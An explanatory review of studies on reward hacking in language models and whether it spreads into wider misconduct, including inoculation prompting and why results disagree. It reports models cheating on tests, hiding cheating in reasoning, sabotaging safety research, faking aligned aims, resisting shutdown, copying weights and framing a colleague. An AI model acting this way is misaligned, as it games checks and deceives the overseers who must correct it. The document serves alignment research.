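Insecure code and poisonous recipes are plainly harmful, but much cheating on tests looks trivial. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless cheating also spreads to other behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models on demonstrations instead of training them with a reward. The 1,073 demonstrations covered 35 kinds of low-stakes task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each, the user explained how they would judge the answer, and the assistant gave a poor answer that did well by that measure. The researchers removed dishonest or harmful answers.

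The fine-tuned models cheated on new tasks and preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work. In a chess game running on a computer it could control, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 tried to cheat 94% of the time. It also described plans for a dictatorship, gave advice on poisoning a husband and tried to avoid being shut down. It gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy its weights to avoid deletion.

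This result depended on the variety of the demonstrations. When Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on only the coding demonstrations, it did not become broadly misaligned. One possible explanation is that a model can fit examples of cheating on code by learning a few coding tricks, but would need many separate tricks to fit examples of cheating in poems, emails and summaries, so a general disposition becomes a simpler way to fit the data. Taylor and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and that they trained on demonstrations instead of using reinforcement learning.

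### Cheating learned from reward

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the strongest result with actual rewards in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in developing its products and that were open to cheating. Anthropic's models seldom discovered the cheats on their own, so the researchers told them about the cheats, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added to an extra stage of pretraining.

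*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) summarises MacDiarmid's finding that models which learned to cheat did badly on all the tests of wider misconduct. For instance, they cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims. When MacDiarmid's team used one of these models to help with a real safety-research project, it tried to sabotage the work, although nothing in the coding rewards had favoured sabotage.

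This is the best evidence that rewarded cheating can produce more than a set of tricks, but it doesn't clearly separate a dishonest character from a drive for reward. Evans described cases in which a model reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. Such a model has learned both to talk about reward as its goal and to deceive people about it.

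OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on about 80% of coding tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, which looks for malicious or illegal advice. But compared with a version that a stricter grader had kept from cheating, it more often claimed to know answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 demonstrations of cheating showed the same pattern, and its toxic-persona feature became somewhat more active. A test for malice alone would have missed that these models had become less honest.

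The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce MacDiarmid's result with public models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. They rewarded the models for passing tests on programming-contest problems, and left three ways to cheat. In some runs, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In others, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats.

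All four models learned to cheat in most runs with the prompts, but only the Olmo models did with documents alone. Wider misconduct was inconsistent. The worst of the models trained with documents alone had an average misconduct rate of 12.8%, mostly because of one test in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. The model did this 65% of the time, but its misconduct rates on three other tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. The documents had raised misconduct in two of the four models before any reward training, so cheating was not the only cause.

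Golechha and colleagues noticed that misconduct may depend on the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With a stronger penalty, models often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. Without the penalty, their reasoning mentioned the cheating, and misconduct was higher. The researchers suggest that cheating without reasoning about it may be closer to a memorised trick. However, they compared few runs, and a model that hides its reasoning may also hide its misconduct from the tests.

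### Permission to cheat

A short addition to the training prompt can largely prevent cheating from spreading into wider misconduct. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, then leave this permission out afterwards. The persona selection model explains the effect in terms of what each training example implies about the model's character. Cheating without permission suggests dishonesty, but a helpful character might also cheat when told that it is allowed. If helpful and dishonest characters are equally likely to cheat with permission, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the odds of a dishonest character stay the same. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

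*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation that does not require characters. The prompt already makes the model show the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to show it in general. Suppose a model gives a demonstrated cheat a probability of 1% when the prompt doesn't permit cheating and 50% when it does. Permission then lowers the loss on the demonstration from −ln 0.01 = 4.6 to −ln 0.5 = 0.7 before any weight changes, which leaves much less for training to correct.

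This can work for traits that have no moral significance. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give playful, brief answers. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as under ordinary training, but hardly any briefer. Removing the pressure to learn a trait can therefore be enough to largely prevent a model from learning it, whatever the trait implies about character.

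Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that models trained with permission to cheat in MacDiarmid's experiments still cheated, but that this did not lead to wider misconduct. They obtained a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with tests made deliberately incorrect so that honest solutions would fail, and described possible cheats in the prompt. Within 24 training steps, the models were cheating almost every time, and their misconduct on other evaluations rose as the cheating began. When the prompt permitted cheating, the models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

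Golechha and colleagues did not see such a clear benefit. They trained a small Olmo model separately with each of six prompts, and the highest misconduct on two of their tests came from runs that used inoculation prompts. With only one run per prompt, this could be chance.

Permission may also hide misconduct instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on demonstrations with an inoculation prompt behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, under conditions closer to reward training, where the models learned from their own outputs or from demonstrations that included reasoning. The inoculation prompt had changed the circumstances in which the models misbehaved, so training had selected a conditional rule.

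### Cheating without wider misconduct

MacDiarmid, Golechha and Jose told the models about cheating beforehand in all their reward experiments. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a wide range of coding tasks without telling the models about cheating, and let them find the cheats by trial and error. They varied the tasks so that no single memorised trick would work on all of them, but the models sometimes found more general tricks than the researchers had expected.

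Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. They also cheated more than the original models on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game and exercises from Taylor's collection. In one new task, the model could speed up a calculation by using more processors than allowed. It became more likely to cheat on this task as training went on, and it found methods the researchers had not foreseen.

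This carried over only in part. The models rarely cheated on some tasks where Yudelson and Ivanov expected them to cheat every time. A model would typically try the first trick that came up and then stop, even when a little exploration would have revealed how the task was scored. On the few occasions when a model found the scoring rule in a maze task, it exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had mostly learned a set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them. A strong drive for reward should have improved scores more evenly across tasks, although they acknowledge that the models may not have been capable enough to act on such a drive.

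The models showed almost no wider misconduct. They scored close to zero on five of the six tests that MacDiarmid's team had used, and the original Kimi model also sometimes failed the sixth. Misaligned answers to the questions from Betley's experiment stayed at around 1%.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to produce a bad character. Partway through training, they added a prompt saying that cheating was a clear sign of a broken and unsafe model. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, so the models were earning reward by disobeying an explicit moral instruction. According to the persona selection model, this should be strong evidence of a bad character, yet misconduct on other tests hardly changed. This is the clearest case in which the theory's most natural prediction failed, although the models never mentioned the warning in the reasoning the researchers read and may have learned to ignore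 it.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several respects at once.

| Study | Models | Source of the cheats | Training | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Documents or prompts | Reward on tasks from product development | Strong on all tests |
| Taylor and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and three others | Demonstrations | 1,073 examples of 35 kinds of task | Clear in GPT-4.1; none from coding examples alone |
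| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents, prompts or both | Reward on contest problems with three cheats | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts, with or without documents | Reward on 103 problems | Clear, and stronger with documents |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 | Trial and error | Reward on varied coding tasks | Almost none |

Documents mainly change the supply, because they affect what a model knows about cheating and associates with it before it receives any reward. Jose and Stastny tested this most directly by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. When questioned, the model approved of cheating, even when challenged. They then gave it the same reward training as before. If approval in documents worked like permission in a prompt,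 misconduct should have stayed low.

Instead it rose further. On a combined misconduct score that runs from 0 to 1, each run with the documents scored higher than every run without them. Much of this gap came from one test, because the documents had already raised misconduct on it before reward training. Without that test, reward training raised the original Llama's score from 0.265 to 0.298, and that of the model trained on documents from 0.298 to 0.432. The same kind of reward training therefore raised the score about four times as much in the model trained on documents.

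Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with general misbehaviour, and that the documents strengthened this link even though they praised cheating. They had more success creating a new link, between cheating and judging actions by their consequences. They trained Llama on about 19,000 documents saying that models that cheat tend to judge actions this way, then rewarded it for cheating. It then relied more on consequences when reasoning about ethical questions, while the original Llama did not after the same rewards. Jose and Stastny warn that they used one model and one set of tasks, and that more or better documents might have overridden the old link.

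Yudelson and Ivanov consider a similar explanation of their result. Documents may teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait with a bad reputation, while a model that discovers cheats for itself may learn them as useful techniques. The results in the table fit this loosely. But MacDiarmid's models also became misaligned when they learned about the cheats only from prompts, so documents can't be necessary for misalignment. A prompt might activate the same associations.

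The choice of model also affects which behaviours training can select from, since each model brings its own pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that both Golechha's and Yudelson's teams trained, showed little wider misconduct in either study, so the two results conflict less than they first seem to. Golechha and colleagues suggest that public models may associate cheating less strongly with wrongdoing than Anthropic's do, or have a weaker sense of their own identity, which would make it harder for them to go from "I am doing bad things" to "I am bad". Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the average misconduct of their larger Olmo model by only about 4 percentage points, which suggests that this model is fairly resistant to emergent misalignment of any kind. However, Yudelson and Ivanov found that both of their models became broadly misaligned when trained on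 demonstrations. Those two models could therefore represent a bad character, but rewards for cheating did not select it.

A reader of their post suggested another difference in supply. By 2026, pretraining text could include many accounts of coding assistants that cheat on tests but are otherwise harmless. A model that learns to cheat could then adopt that character instead of a generally malicious one. The reader thought this possible for Kimi but unlikely for GPT-OSS.

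Variety of tasks mainly changes the selection, and researchers disagree about whether it makes wider misconduct more or less likely. Golechha and colleagues expect more varied cheats to increase it, because a model can memorise three tricks but would need something general to handle many. Taylor's result with demonstrations supports this. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that variety might reduce it, because constantly repeating a few tricks might teach a model that it is a cheat, while using many different ones might teach it a collection of techniques. They admit that they thought of this after seeing their results, and doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's. Their tasks were also nearly all about software, so they had little of the kind of variety that mattered for Taylor's models. None of the reward studies changed only the variety of tasks.

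Permission in the prompt also changes selection, because it alters how strongly the same cheating favours a dishonest character. The length of training and the penalty for moving away from the starting model also affect how far selection goes. In Golechha's experiments, misconduct was more common without this penalty. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty either, so its absence is unlikely to explain why they found so little misconduct. They think they may have trained too briefly or with poor settings, especially for Kimi. But Jose and Stastny's models changed within 24 steps, so short training alone is not a convincing explanation.

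Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure and publish. One reader pointed out that Yudelson and Ivanov's tests might have missed misconduct that appears only when a prompt resembles the training tasks. Another wrote that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating had failed before MacDiarmid's paper appeared, and that nobody had published them. If so, the published studies make the spread from cheating to wider misconduct look more common than it is.
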